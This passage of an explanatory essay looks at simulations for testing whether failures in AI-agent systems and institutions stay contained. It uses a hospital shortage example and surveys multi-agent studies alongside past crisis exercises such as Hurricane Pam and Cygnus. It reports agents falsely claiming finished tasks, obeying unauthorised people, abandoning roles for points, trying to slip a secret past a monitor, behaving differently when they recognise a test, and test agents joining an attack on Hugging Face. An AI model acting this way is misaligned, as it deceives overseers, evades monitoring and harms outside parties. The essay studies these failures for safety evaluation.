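A designer can reply that the simulation's rules, rather than the language model, should impose institutional constraints. The rules can delay a message for six hours, block a release that lacks the right signature and leave no lawyer on duty at weekends. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a similar division in an emergency-planning simulation of up to 13,000 people at a stadium. A language model generates each person's actions and speech, and a program with fixed rules moves them around.

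A software rule that imposes delays is much better than asking a model to pretend to be slow, because the rule would hold whatever the model wrote. In the Arctic game, the prompt added 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight if NATO used force, but adjustments of this size made no meaningful difference to the model's behaviour. Wolfe suggests that future games give the simulated state named leaders, limited resources and points of friction.

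However, the designer can write down only the delays that somebody knows about. If nobody has noticed that the deputy can't legally sign, the rules will let the deputy sign, and the simulation won't expose a gap that a real exercise might have.

Delays also change under pressure. A frightened director may skip the legal check, or may ask for a second opinion because the newspapers have called. A fixed ten-hour delay accounts for neither, and having a model guess which will happen means relying on it again to predict how people behave.

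The result can also depend on the numbers the designer chooses. If the lawyers take five hours instead of ten, the vials arrive after 35 hours and the failure stays bounded. A designer who isn't sure how long the lawyers would take shouldn't report either outcome as a finding.

Varying the delay and reporting where the outcome changes is more honest. Delivery takes 12 of the 36 hours, so the authority has just under 24 to decide. This calculation doesn't need the stand-ins, but they can help estimate how long supplies will last. If hospitals hoard when they hear rumours, the second hospital may run out after 30 hours, which leaves the authority less than 18. The organisers can then ask the real authority to show that it can decide in that time in a Saturday drill.

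If the organisers can get an official for more than a drill, that person should ideally play the authority, with models standing in for some of the other roles. The organisers should then delay the models' replies by as long as a real hospital or supplier would take to answer. Some players in the Arctic game said the model's speed put them under constant pressure, and if an official rushes because the software answers in seconds, the simulation no longer shows how long the authority takes.

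## Simulations with working AI agents

A script can set out the whole crisis for the official who plays the health authority, including an order for 810 vials. If the organisers instead connect the real ordering agent and change its stock figure from 900 vials to 90, they can't be sure what it will do. It might order 810 vials, ask the pharmacist to count the shelf, or pass the wrong figure to the supplier's agents before anyone has looked at it.

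Live agents make their own errors, so a simulation can expose failures that the scenario's writers did not anticipate. The agents can also do real harm. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests got onto the internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Building the simulation and putting it under stress

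Reid and colleagues divide such a simulation into four parts. The environment is the world that the agents observe and change, here the stock, the deliveries and the imaginary patients. The agents should have the same model, instructions, tools and memory that they will have at work. The infrastructure carries their messages and shared data. Control mechanisms, such as access rights and monitoring, limit what the agents can do.

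None of the four parts is a person, so the hospitals would have to add the pharmacists and the duty official themselves.

The simulation also has to run for several rounds, because an agent's behaviour depends on the messages and events it has already received and may change a lot over time. The agents at the other five hospitals, for example, order extra only after their deliveries fall short, so an evaluator who gave each of them a single test order would see nothing wrong.

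Organisers then put the system under stress. They can cut a communication channel, break a tool, withhold a fact from one agent, give two agents conflicting goals or insert a malfunctioning agent. They can also add agents until the group's behaviour changes abruptly. To find rare failures, Reid and colleagues prefer these interventions to a long series of ordinary runs, where such failures may never appear.

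They also advise rewording the agents' instructions without changing the meaning. If the shortage spreads under one wording and stops under another, the result reflects the wording more than the hospitals. A new tool or a revised instruction can change an agent's behaviour so much that it is effectively a different agent, so a hospital that updates its ordering agent in March can't rely on an exercise from February.

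Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. If 2% of runs fail and the factor is five, the hospitals should plan for a 10% failure rate. But the method offers no protection against a failure that the simulation never produced, because multiplying an observed rate of zero still gives zero.

### Agents that fail only in groups

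The strongest reason for testing agents together is that a safeguard that works in a single agent can fail in a group. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model ambiguous requests, such as a trip to a city whose name several places share. Working alone, the model asked the user which one they meant. When the same model had to turn the request into instructions for other agents, it did not ask in any of the three trials run for each of four scenarios.

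The model in the group also had a job description, so the comparison can't show whether the job or the group suppressed the question. The distinction hardly matters for a hospital, where an ordering agent always has a job.

Huang and colleagues built 15 scenarios in which agents trade, share resources, pass work along a chain or reach a joint decision. They repeated each condition, usually three to ten times, and tried to change one feature of the interaction at a time.

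| What the researchers counted as failure | Result |
|---|---|
| Three sellers raise prices or keep them high | 1 of 5 runs with basic instructions, 0 of 5 with advice to think long-term, 3 of 5 with a patient "personality" as well |
| An agent passes false values to a colleague that cannot check them | All 8 runs; 72 of 128 reports were false |
| A summary agent accepts a popular but false news story | 6 of 10 runs |
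| A medical team adopts the wrong plan of a "senior" agent | 0 of 10 runs without a note on its experience, 10 of 10 with one |
| Agents leave two unattractive but necessary tasks undone | 3 of 3 runs |
| A warehouse agent abandons its assigned role | 9 of 10 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0 of 10 with GPT-4o mini |
| Two agents pass a secret number by a monitor | 0 of 10 runs |

The medical result matters most for containment. Five agents worked in sequence. The second produced the correct plan from clinical guidelines, the third recommended a wrong one, the fourth checked for allergies and dangerous doses, and the fifth wrote the final plan. In half the runs, the instructions to the last two agents described the third as highly experienced but added that authorities can be wrong. This made the team choose the wrong plan every time.

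The checker and the writer were supposed to be separate barriers, and one piece of text defeated both. Testing either agent alone would probably miss this common-cause failure. In the hospitals, a line such as "this order comes from the regional specialist centre" might have the same effect on every agent that reads it.

Another scenario resembles the supplier's rationing. Five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power. If they request more than 20 in total, the server cuts everyone's share, and the cut grows with the excess. When each asks for 4, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 while the rest still ask for 4, it gets about 5.6 and the others get about 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets only 2.

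Telling the agents to put the system first reduced the over-requesting but did not end it, even though they received a report on the cuts after every round. The hospitals should therefore be cautious about trying to fix hoarding by asking agents to be considerate. A cap on each hospital's order would apply regardless of what the agents did.

The percentages don't transfer to real deployments because Huang and colleagues designed each scenario so that a particular failure could occur, and often so that an agent would gain from it. The figure of six false verdicts in ten, for example, comes from a scenario with seven agents impressed by popularity and three that checked carefully. Large differences between conditions are more useful. Chance could easily explain why high prices occurred in one of five runs under one condition and three of five under another, but it can't plausibly explain a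 difference between 0 of 10 and 10 of 10.

The one-change-at-a-time design is also less strict than it sounds. Huang and colleagues say they keep the agents' instructions fixed, yet in several scenarios, including the medical one, the change is a sentence in the instructions. Some of the models are also now old. Newer ones may ask more questions, but the warehouse result suggests that capability can also make matters worse, because the stronger model abandoned its role when doing so earned it more points.

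### Five towns and one run of each

Short scenarios with a handful of agents can't show how a group changes over weeks. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents, more than 40 places and over 120 tools. Agents had to maintain their energy to survive. They could propose rules at a town hall, and a proposal took effect if 70% approved it. Every town had the same written rules against theft, violence and arson, and only the language models differed between towns.

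| Model behind the agents | Alive after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | No crimes; 98% of votes were in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Crimes accumulated throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Violence and arson; everyone died within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Few crimes, but no votes and little coordination |
| A mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Many votes, little agreement, crimes that rose and then levelled off |

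The Gemini town would have stayed within a limit on deaths but could have exceeded a limit on crimes within days. The Claude town looks safest on both measures, but near-unanimous voting is a poor sign in a body that is supposed to catch mistakes. Akkil and colleagues class approval above 85% as a rubber stamp on their own scale.

The mixed town is most relevant to the hospitals, because their agents could easily come from different companies. Akkil and colleagues report that agents built on a given model behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves, and conclude that safety tests should cover the whole system. Huang and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion.

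Akkil and colleagues also suggest that the mixed town's crimes may have levelled off because some restraint emerged. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents died, leaving fewer to commit crimes.

The published figures come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran every configuration several times, report that the broad pattern held, and chose a representative run to publish. This is better than running each configuration once, but readers have to trust that the results were consistent, and another run could have ended with one or six survivors instead of three.

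Ten agents in one town share a history, so one fire or one bad vote can affect all of them, and they can't be counted as ten separate trials. Fifteen days of detailed records from one town are therefore only one observation for estimating how often a mixed town loses most of its inhabitants. One collapse wouldn't establish that most such towns collapse, because a single run would have a one-in-three chance of ending that way even if two-thirds of them survived.

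One run is enough to prove that a town with clear rules and a working voting system can lose everyone in four days, which is a warning for any organisation that plans to rely on written rules alone. The researchers would need many runs and several mixtures to say whether mixed towns are safer or more dangerous than uniform ones, because the result in one mixture may depend on which model happened to get which role.

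The researchers changed only the models between the five towns, so these are not strictly crisis simulations. Their platform can also stage shocks, such as a sudden shortage, a broken service or a rogue agent. Running one town ten times with a shock and ten times without it would test containment better than running five towns with no shock.

### People dealing with working agents

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks with six working AI agents, four built on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran around the clock on isolated machines and had email accounts, persistent memory, a chat service and broad powers over their own files. Some of the researchers used them normally, and others tried to make them fail.

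The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, damaged their own systems and used resources without limit. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In a dispute over confidential information, one agent disabled its own email program without reliably checking that the information was gone.

Several agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Organisers of any exercise with live agents should therefore record outcomes from the systems the agents act on. If the hospital's agent reports that it has cancelled the order for 810 vials, the evaluators should check the ordering system. Reid and colleagues similarly warn that the reasoning agents write out may not match the process that produced their actions.

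Shapira and colleagues looked for counterexamples. One convincing case proves that a weakness exists, so they didn't need to count how often each failure occurred, and we can't estimate that from their eleven case studies. They also describe attempts that failed, including refusals to help with deception and a case in which agents coordinated over a suspicious request.

The study's participants were researchers trying to break the agents, so they behaved like attackers, whereas a hospital pharmacist with 200 orders to check mostly wants to finish the shift. The study is therefore good evidence about how agents respond to pressure from people, but it provides little evidence about whether busy staff would notice an agent's mistake.

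People also kept the agents running. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and someone would notice and restart them or tell the agent to check its email. Even when told to act on their own, the agents usually asked for instructions. In a containment exercise, organisers should log every such intervention, because a technician can stop a cascade by accident and the organisers might then credit a barrier that did nothing in their after-action report.

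### Rules that agents write for themselves

The health authority could respond to a shortage by changing the rules, for instance by rationing according to past use. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests whether a simulated institution can change its rules in time, using five agents that share a fishery for up to 12 rounds.

Each agent needs 7 fish a round. The fish left in the lake double after each catch, up to the lake's capacity. A lake that holds 100 can therefore supply 50 a round indefinitely, more than the 35 that five agents need. In the harshest version, the capacity falls to 56 and the sustainable catch to 28, enough for only four agents.

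The agents discuss the problem, write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Software tests each law before the vote and carries it out if a majority approves. Unlike the moderator in Snow Globe, the software can't invent a decision that nobody made.

Rehm counted a run as successful if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. With a plentiful lake, 21 of 40 runs succeeded without lawmaking and 30 of 40 succeeded with it, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons Rehm made. With the dying lake, no runs succeeded without lawmaking and only one of 40 succeeded with it.

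The agents often proposed laws that would have reduced demand by expelling a member, but they rarely passed them. To find out why, Rehm varied how the ballot presented one such law. It received 8% of votes when the preview named the member who would be expelled at once, and 55% when the same removal would happen in a later round and the preview named nobody. Showing voters the full program did not eliminate this difference.

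Letting the models reason at greater length raised success with the dying lake to 11 of 40 runs, and so did giving the group a reserve of 100 fish at the start. All eleven successes with longer reasoning involved removing members, while ten of the eleven with a reserve kept all five members. Rehm's measure counts only starvation, so a group can expel members and still succeed. By a similar measure, a health authority that cut off one hospital could be counted as having contained a shortage.

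The runs that failed despite having a reserve are just as relevant. Five agents need 7 more fish a round than the lake can supply, so the reserve of 100 fish would cover the gap for 14 rounds, two more than the game lasts, if the agents otherwise fished sustainably. Yet 29 of the 40 groups failed. The agents could use the reserve only by passing a law to release the fish, much as the hospitals' vials stay in the warehouse until someone with the power to release them acts.

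These agents are weak evidence about real officials. In the ballot tests, a single sentence about the agents' duties or interests could move their support for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%, and no human institution is known to be swayed that easily. The experiment is more useful to people designing simulations. If the form a real official uses names the hospital that will lose supplies, the form in the simulation should name it too.

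Simulated institutions can also record decisions that nobody carried out. The mixed town in *Emergence World* approved a proposal to create a new agent called Lux, and the town hall marked it as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days on a welcome protocol and an open letter to Lux. Evaluators of the hospital exercise should count the reserve as released only when the vials arrive.

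### When an agent recognises a test

All these results matter only if agents act in a simulation roughly as they would at work. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make them act differently. A simulated hospital is full of clues that it is a test, such as an inbox with no old messages, suppliers that exist nowhere else, and a stock figure that drops tenfold on the third morning.

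Suppose an ordering agent that receives a wrong stock figure places a harmful order 10% of the time in real use. In the simulation, it recognises the test in 80% of runs and then double-checks everything, so the organisers see a harmful order in only 2% of runs. A safety factor of five would correct this exactly, but to choose five they would have to know how often the agent had recognised the test. More runs would only make them more confident in the wrong estimate, because each run has the same bias.

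Agents that recognise an exercise may distort a measure of containment more than they distort a single error rate. If all six hospitals use the same model, all six agents may recognise the exercise and act more carefully at the same time. The simulated shortage would then stop at the first hospital, even though a real one would spread to the sixth.

When agents recognise a test, the system can also look more dangerous than it is. The towns in *Emergence World* offered tools for punching, stealing and arson. A model that takes such a town for a game may use these tools more freely than it would use any power it had in a real pharmacy. The headline failure rates in this section do not separate runs where agents recognised a test from runs where they did not.

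Organisers can try to measure the problem by showing a fresh copy of the model some records from the simulation and some from ordinary work, and asking which are which. If it guesses no better than chance, that is mildly reassuring. The result holds only for that model and that simulation, so organisers would have to repeat the check after every update.

They can also remove clues that the agent is being tested. Replaying a real month of orders, including long stretches in which nothing happens, gives the agent less to notice than an invented emergency would. Reading the agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests catches some cases, but the absence of such remarks proves little if the reasoning doesn't reflect what drives the agent's actions. Studying the model's internal workings might one day detect more cases, though Reid and colleagues described those methods as largely undeveloped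 in 2025.

Reid and colleagues also recommend moving in stages, from simulation to an isolated copy of the real system, then a small supervised trial, and finally full use with monitoring. If an agent checks stock figures in the simulation but stops checking in the trial, the organisers find the difference while the stakes are still fairly low. But staff watch a trial more closely than ordinary work, so people may hide the failures that the trial should reveal.

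The organisers can test containment more robustly by taking over the agent's account and placing the worst orders its permissions allow, rather than relying on its good behaviour. If the supplier's order cap and the locked cabinets still keep the shortage to one hospital, that part of the result doesn't depend on whether the first agent recognised the test. The other agents might still recognise it, so the organisers should take over several accounts at once in some runs. This method measures how much damage the permissions allow, but not how likely an agent is to cause it.

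### Which studies had everyone in the room

The four experiments with live agents each leave out at least one part of a mixed system.

| Study | People | Agents | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | None | Small groups in 15 scenarios | Assigned roles and fixed rules |
| Akkil and colleagues | None | Ten in each of five towns | A town hall whose votes take effect |
| Rehm | None | Five at a shared fishery | Laws that the agents write |
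| Shapira and colleagues | Twenty researchers | Six, with working tools | None beyond each agent's owner |

None of the four had people, agents and institutions all acting. The RAND exercises and the Carnegie Mellon flood platform didn't either, because RAND's agents were scripted and Carnegie Mellon's only advise. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes TerraLingua, another society of language agents, where resources are limited and agents have finite lifespans.

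Guidance for organisations has the same emphasis. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* concentrates on how agents affect one another and treats their dealings with people as secondary. Unlike the 2025 report, which considers a single organisation, it distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. Any one organisation manages fewer of the controls in the second setting, and fewer still in the third.

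The hospital network doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because each hospital governs its own ordering agent but shares no rules with the supplier for handling a shortage.

A first combined experiment could take less than ten days. Organisers could repeat Huang and colleagues' medical chain with a human pharmacist as the checker, using a different pharmacist for each run and telling half of them that the colleague who made the wrong recommendation is highly experienced. They could then add a duty official with the power to stop the plan, and see whether a warning from the pharmacist reaches the official before the plan goes ahead.

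## What earlier exercises showed when the real event came

Simulations with working AI agents are too new to have been checked against many real crises. Emergency managers, health officials and bank supervisors have run exercises for much longer, and in several cases the event they simulated, or one much like it, happened within a few years.

An exercise can fail to protect anyone in three ways. It can miss a problem, reveal one that nobody then fixes, or test a different event from the one that comes. Making the scenario more realistic is the obvious way to catch missed problems, but it does not help an organisation that has already listed its weaknesses and has not fixed them.

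### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, FEMA brought together up to 300 local, state and federal officials in Louisiana to plan for a fictional hurricane called Pam. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), the record of a hearing that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held after Hurricane Katrina, describes the scenario. A slow storm of moderate strength pushes water over the New Orleans levees and floods most of the city to a depth of 10 to 20 feet. More than a million people evacuate, and up to 60,000 die.

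Sean Fontenot, who had led planning at Louisiana's emergency office, told the senators that the exercise was meant to produce a plan, not to test one. The players worked in separate rooms on subjects such as search and rescue, shelter and temporary medical care, and used the scenario's figures to draft part of the plan each day. Nobody formally evaluated them. Fontenot said the organisers would have been happy with 70% of a plan.

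The planners had 53 days to prepare an exercise that would normally take six months to a year. Louisiana had first asked FEMA for help in August 2000, but the project stalled after the attacks of September 2001 and lost its funding in January 2002. When money arrived in 2004, it was less than the state wanted. According to Susan Collins, the committee's chairman, the state agency responded by dropping evacuation before the storm and the possibility that the levees would break from the exercise.

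In the scenario, the levees overflowed but did not break. Overflow is a milder failure because it stops once the storm surge falls, while a broken levee keeps letting water in.

The organisers then postponed a follow-up session planned for September 2004. Collins said the critical workshops did not resume until late July 2005, although a FEMA official at the same hearing listed a workshop in November 2004. The plan was still unfinished when Katrina struck on 29 August 2005.

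Two days before Katrina hit, a FEMA briefing warned that its effects would exceed those projected in the Hurricane Pam exercise. The levees broke and New Orleans flooded. The Senate committee's final report, *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), says that more than 1,500 people died and that tens of thousands along the coast lacked basic essentials for almost a week. Pam's scenario had included overcrowded shelters without enough food and water, thousands of people trapped by floods, and hospitals running out of generator fuel.

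The exercise left out the levee breaches, but the players had listed most of what went wrong afterwards on their own worksheets. The omission probably mattered less than it seems, because the night before landfall the Department of Homeland Security circulated a warning that a storm this strong could breach the levees and leave New Orleans under water for weeks. Officials had that warning without Pam, but they still needed a finished plan and the buses and supplies to carry it out.

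*Hurricane Katrina* also concludes that Pam and other exercises had warned all levels of government. It faults Louisiana as well as the federal government for the gaps, finding that the state should have given more thought to filling them with its own money.

### Whether Pam saved lives

Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that some state and local officials believed Pam had limited the harm, despite widespread criticism of the response. For example, Collins said that the Louisiana National Guard used lessons from Pam when it positioned and distributed food and water, and that the state health department used Pam's ideas for assessing people after their rescue.

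These claims are specific enough to check by comparing the Guard's supply plans from before and after July 2004 and seeing whether the changes got water to people sooner.

Jesse St. Amant, the emergency director of Plaquemines Parish, went much further. He called the exercise a success, said its lessons had helped local officials with evacuation, and told the senators that the death toll could have been 100,000.

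The Pam exercise can't be credited with the difference between its 60,000 simulated deaths and Katrina's death toll, because the simulated storm hit New Orleans directly, while Katrina passed about 15 miles to the east. The exercise also largely left out evacuation. The state learned more about that from Hurricane Ivan, which caused huge traffic jams in September 2004 and led officials to revise their plan for getting cars out of the city.

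The witnesses were not neutral either. St. Amant had taken part and pressed for the funding, and Fontenot had since joined the company that developed the scenario. There is also no good comparison group, because the project covered thirteen parishes chosen for their vulnerability, so any parish left out was probably in less danger to begin with.

Pam probably helped with particular tasks, such as moving water and assessing survivors, but there is no good evidence that it changed the scale of the disaster.

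### Exercise Cygnus and the wrong pandemic

The British government held a much larger exercise, called Cygnus, in October 2016. For three days, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local agencies and six prisons responded to a simulated influenza pandemic. *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the country's public inquiry into Covid-19, examines the exercise and what became of its lessons.

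Exercise Cygnus began in the seventh week of a simulated pandemic, with up to half the population affected and 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Containment had already failed, so the players had to decide how to treat the sick and handle the dead, with no opportunity to stop or slow the virus at the start. Cygnus therefore tested how well the country would cope with an unbounded failure, and ministers could not have learned from it whether an outbreak would stay small.

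The exercise's report said that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. One was that social care would need a great deal of support to take the patients hospitals planned to move there to free beds.

In February 2017, a committee of ministers discussing pandemic flu asked officials to plan for several kinds of pandemic, consider encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home, and look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then drew up a work plan that left out all three.

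The committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, partly because staff had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring. In June 2020, with the real pandemic under way, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

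Hancock knew that a board was dealing with the problem, so Cygnus may have made him less worried without making the country much safer. A minister who had never heard of the exercise might have asked whether the country was ready.

Hallett's best-known finding is that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic." She accepts that giving influenza priority was understandable because it was the biggest predictable risk, but she criticises the UK for effectively excluding other diseases. No exercise in any of the four nations had tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown.

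Officials had also held an exercise about a coronavirus, so planning for the wrong disease is only part of the explanation. In the scenario for Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, three patients with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) arrive in hospital, and the outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. The players asked how South Korea had controlled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people.

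Exercise Alice produced twelve actions, including a paper on the South Korean outbreak and a plan comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and neither the paper nor the plan was complete when Covid-19 arrived. The association that represents local councils did not learn until 2022 that the exercise had taken place.

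Exercise Alice simulated a coronavirus outbreak, but with only 50 cases. Exercise Cygnus simulated a pandemic, but of influenza, and its scenario began after the disease had already spread. Officials could have combined the two scenarios and asked how to stop a new disease that spreads as widely as influenza, but Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England did so.

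### How much better preparation would have helped

Britain is usually compared with South Korea, which built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories after its MERS outbreak. The network could expand testing quickly, and in January 2020 South Korea detected and isolated Covid-19 cases early. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* recounts that Britain gave up community testing in spring 2020, just as infections were taking off. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary when exercises Alice and Cygnus took place, told the inquiry that Britain might even have avoided the first lockdown if it had learned from other countries.

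Hallett concludes more cautiously that the UK would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on past exercises. This seems right, though completing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would not have given the UK a mass testing system, because the exercise did not cover mass testing. Completing them would have helped most with social care, where officials had known about the weakness for years.

South Korea's improvements also followed a real outbreak. The British officials who took part in Exercise Alice discussed the same disease and the same quarantine measures, then returned to other work. Two countries are too few to prove anything, but 17,000 people in quarantine could plausibly change a government's priorities more than a report about 50 fictional patients.

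Ministers told the inquiry that Operation Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, increased its stocks of critical medicines and learned more about its supply chains. These were real benefits from preparing for an entirely different emergency. But the operation also stopped much of the work on pandemics, and Hallett thinks that work would have missed its deadline anyway.

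### Crimson Contagion

The United States rehearsed its response to a pandemic in a simulation called Crimson Contagion, shortly before Covid-19 emerged. The simulation ended with a four-day functional exercise in August 2019, in which participants responded from their own organisations to a new strain of bird flu. They included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. According to HuffPost, citing the New York Times, tourists in the scenario spread the virus from China and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

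Some findings in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) closely resemble what happened in the spring after the exercise. The health department was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. The country could not make enough masks, needles, drugs or vaccines for itself, and would struggle to import them because every other country would want them too. States did not know how to request supplies, and different school closing dates caused confusion.

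During the exercise, only three of the twelve states reported that they were unclear about how the government would distribute the national stockpile, but nearly all twelve said so at the meeting afterwards. Evaluators relying on reports from the exercise itself would have thought the problem was confined to a quarter of the states.

The report said that a pandemic did not count as a major disaster under the relevant law, so FEMA's disaster fund would probably be unavailable. But in 2020 the president declared major disasters in every state, which made the fund available. Real institutions sometimes find a way around a rule that stops them in an exercise, so an exercise can overestimate obstacles to the response, just as it can overestimate safeguards.

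The timing makes it hard to judge what anyone should have done with these results. The assistant secretary in charge signed the covering letter on 9 December 2019, and the report is dated January 2020. The New York Times found that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons, but no government could have built a mask industry in a few weeks.

The better criticism is that many of the weaknesses were old. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 74 exercises on biological emergencies between 2009 and 2019 that involved several federal agencies. The auditors examined reports on 11 of these exercises and on real outbreaks, and found long-standing problems. They also found that the agencies did not routinely study their results together to look for patterns and root causes.

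The agencies had held 74 exercises in eleven years and hardly needed to hold more. Jackson and McKay suggest choosing which functions to exercise next based on what failed in an area's past responses. An agency that did this would notice if the same function kept failing, and could ask why the last exercise had not fixed it.

The Democratic majority of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2022) judged that the initial federal response "failed to effectively mitigate the spread" of Covid-19. Their report concerned a Republican administration, so politics may have influenced its tone.

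The fact that Crimson Contagion simulated influenza rather than a coronavirus explains less than it seems to. The two viruses differ in ways that affect testing, drugs and vaccines, but a department that can't give instructions to other departments has the same trouble with either, and nurses need masks for both.

### European banks that passed

Pam, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion all gave discouraging results. The European bank stress tests of 2010 and 2011 are a harder check on whether exercises can predict that failures will stay contained, because most of the banks passed.

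A stress test is a calculation of how a bank would fare in an invented recession. It focuses on capital, roughly the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts. If losses use up the capital, the bank can't repay everyone.

In July 2010, European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks and failed seven, which together needed €3.5 billion more capital. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later, Ireland agreed to an €85 billion international rescue, in large part because of its banks. In March 2011, a harsher test by Ireland's central bank concluded that four Irish banks needed another €24 billion.

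Eight of the 90 banks in the Europe-wide stress test of July 2011 failed it. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, finished with about twice the capital it needed to pass. By October, Belgium, France and Luxembourg were breaking it up and guaranteeing its debts.

The tests left out two kinds of loss that mattered a great deal, one of which came from government bonds. Banks hold some bonds for trading and record them at market prices, and they plan to keep others until the government repays them. The 2010 test applied falling prices only to the bonds held for trading, on the assumption that no European government would default.

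Suppose a bank has €10 million of capital and €100 million of government bonds, of which it holds €20 million for trading. If prices fall by 20%, the test counts a loss of €4 million on the trading bonds and leaves the bank with €6 million of capital. If the bank has to sell all its bonds at that price, it loses €20 million, which is twice its original capital.

The 2011 test also left out the cash shortages that force banks to sell assets. Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, so it depended on lenders who could leave at any time. The test allowed for higher borrowing costs, but not for lenders refusing to lend at all.

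The supervisors also tested each bank against the same fixed scenario and assumed that its balance sheet would stay the same size. In the calculation, no bank could cause losses at another by selling bonds and pushing down their price, and lenders could not withdraw from the rest after one bank failed. A failure therefore could not spread, however many banks took part.

The test was still useful because supervisors published details of the banks' holdings of government debt, which outside analysts could use to calculate the losses from a default. Investors who made this calculation had better evidence than those who relied on the list of banks that passed.

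The hospitals could make the same mistake if each one tested its own plan. Suppose every plan for a shortage relies on borrowing 100 vials from a neighbour. All six plans would pass when tested separately, because the neighbours have plenty in each test. In a regional shortage, all six would try to borrow and none would lend.

### Exercises in which firms react to one another

Supervisors can find this sort of error by asking many firms about the same crisis and comparing the answers. The Bank of England did this in 2023 and 2024 with about fifty banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms. Each firm worked out what it would do during ten days of severe turmoil in financial markets. The Bank then estimated the joint effect of their answers on prices and lending, and let the firms respond to it in a second round.

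Some firms had planned to get through the crisis by borrowing from banks, but the banks said they would be unwilling to lend more. Each plan was reasonable for the firm that made it, and nobody could have found the contradiction by testing any one firm alone.

The Bank did not pass or fail individual firms. That probably made their answers more honest, since a hedge fund had less reason to hide that it would quickly sell everything. But the firms only said what they would do, and people describing their plans outside a crisis may overestimate how calmly they would follow them in one.

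If an AI agent decides when a fund sells, the fund's managers can only guess at the answers to the Bank's questions. The fund would do better to connect the agent to the simulated market and let it trade. The Bank could then send all the agents the combined prices after each round and learn whether agents built on the same model tend to sell at the same time.

### Which failure happened where

These cases rarely fit neatly into one type of failure, because an exercise can miss one problem and find another.

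| Exercise | What it missed | What it found but nobody fixed in time | How the real event differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | Broken levees, most of the evacuation | Shelter, supplies and medical care | Slightly: the storm passed to the east |
| Exercise Alice | Spread beyond a few dozen cases | Quarantine plans, lessons from South Korea | A different coronavirus and a far larger outbreak |
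| Exercise Cygnus | Stopping the virus at the start | Social care and other shortages of capacity | A coronavirus instead of influenza |
| Crimson Contagion | Whether the disaster fund could be opened | Authority over other departments, medical supplies | A coronavirus instead of influenza |
| Bank stress tests | Losses on bonds held to maturity, lenders leaving | Little, since most banks passed | A worse crisis than the scenario |

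Predictions of failure held up much better than reassuring results. Pam's players expected hospitals and shelters to be overwhelmed, and they were. Cygnus concluded that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic, and social care did struggle when one came. Dexia and the Irish banks passed their stress tests but needed rescue within months.

One convincing failure is enough to prove a weakness, and the same weakness often exists in other emergencies. But this list includes only exercises that came before disasters. It leaves out exercises that warned of trouble but were followed by ten quiet years, and banks that passed their stress tests and stayed healthy.

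A better exercise would not have shortened the list of problems that nobody fixed. In Britain, money and staff went to more urgent work, officials changed jobs and took their knowledge with them, and few people outside government knew enough to complain. Hallett recommends that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. These deadlines would make it embarrassing to leave a lesson unassigned, but they impose no other penalty.

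### Graded exercises at nuclear power stations

American nuclear power stations face a stronger penalty. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the US government made emergency plans for the surrounding area a condition of running a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, evaluates the company's staff, while FEMA evaluates the state, local and tribal governments that would have to protect people nearby.

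These governments normally take part in a full exercise every two years for the area within about ten miles of the plant. They have to alert residents, decide whether people should leave or stay indoors, measure radiation, and check evacuees for contamination. Evaluators compare the governments' actions with written criteria.

FEMA sorts the problems by how much they matter.

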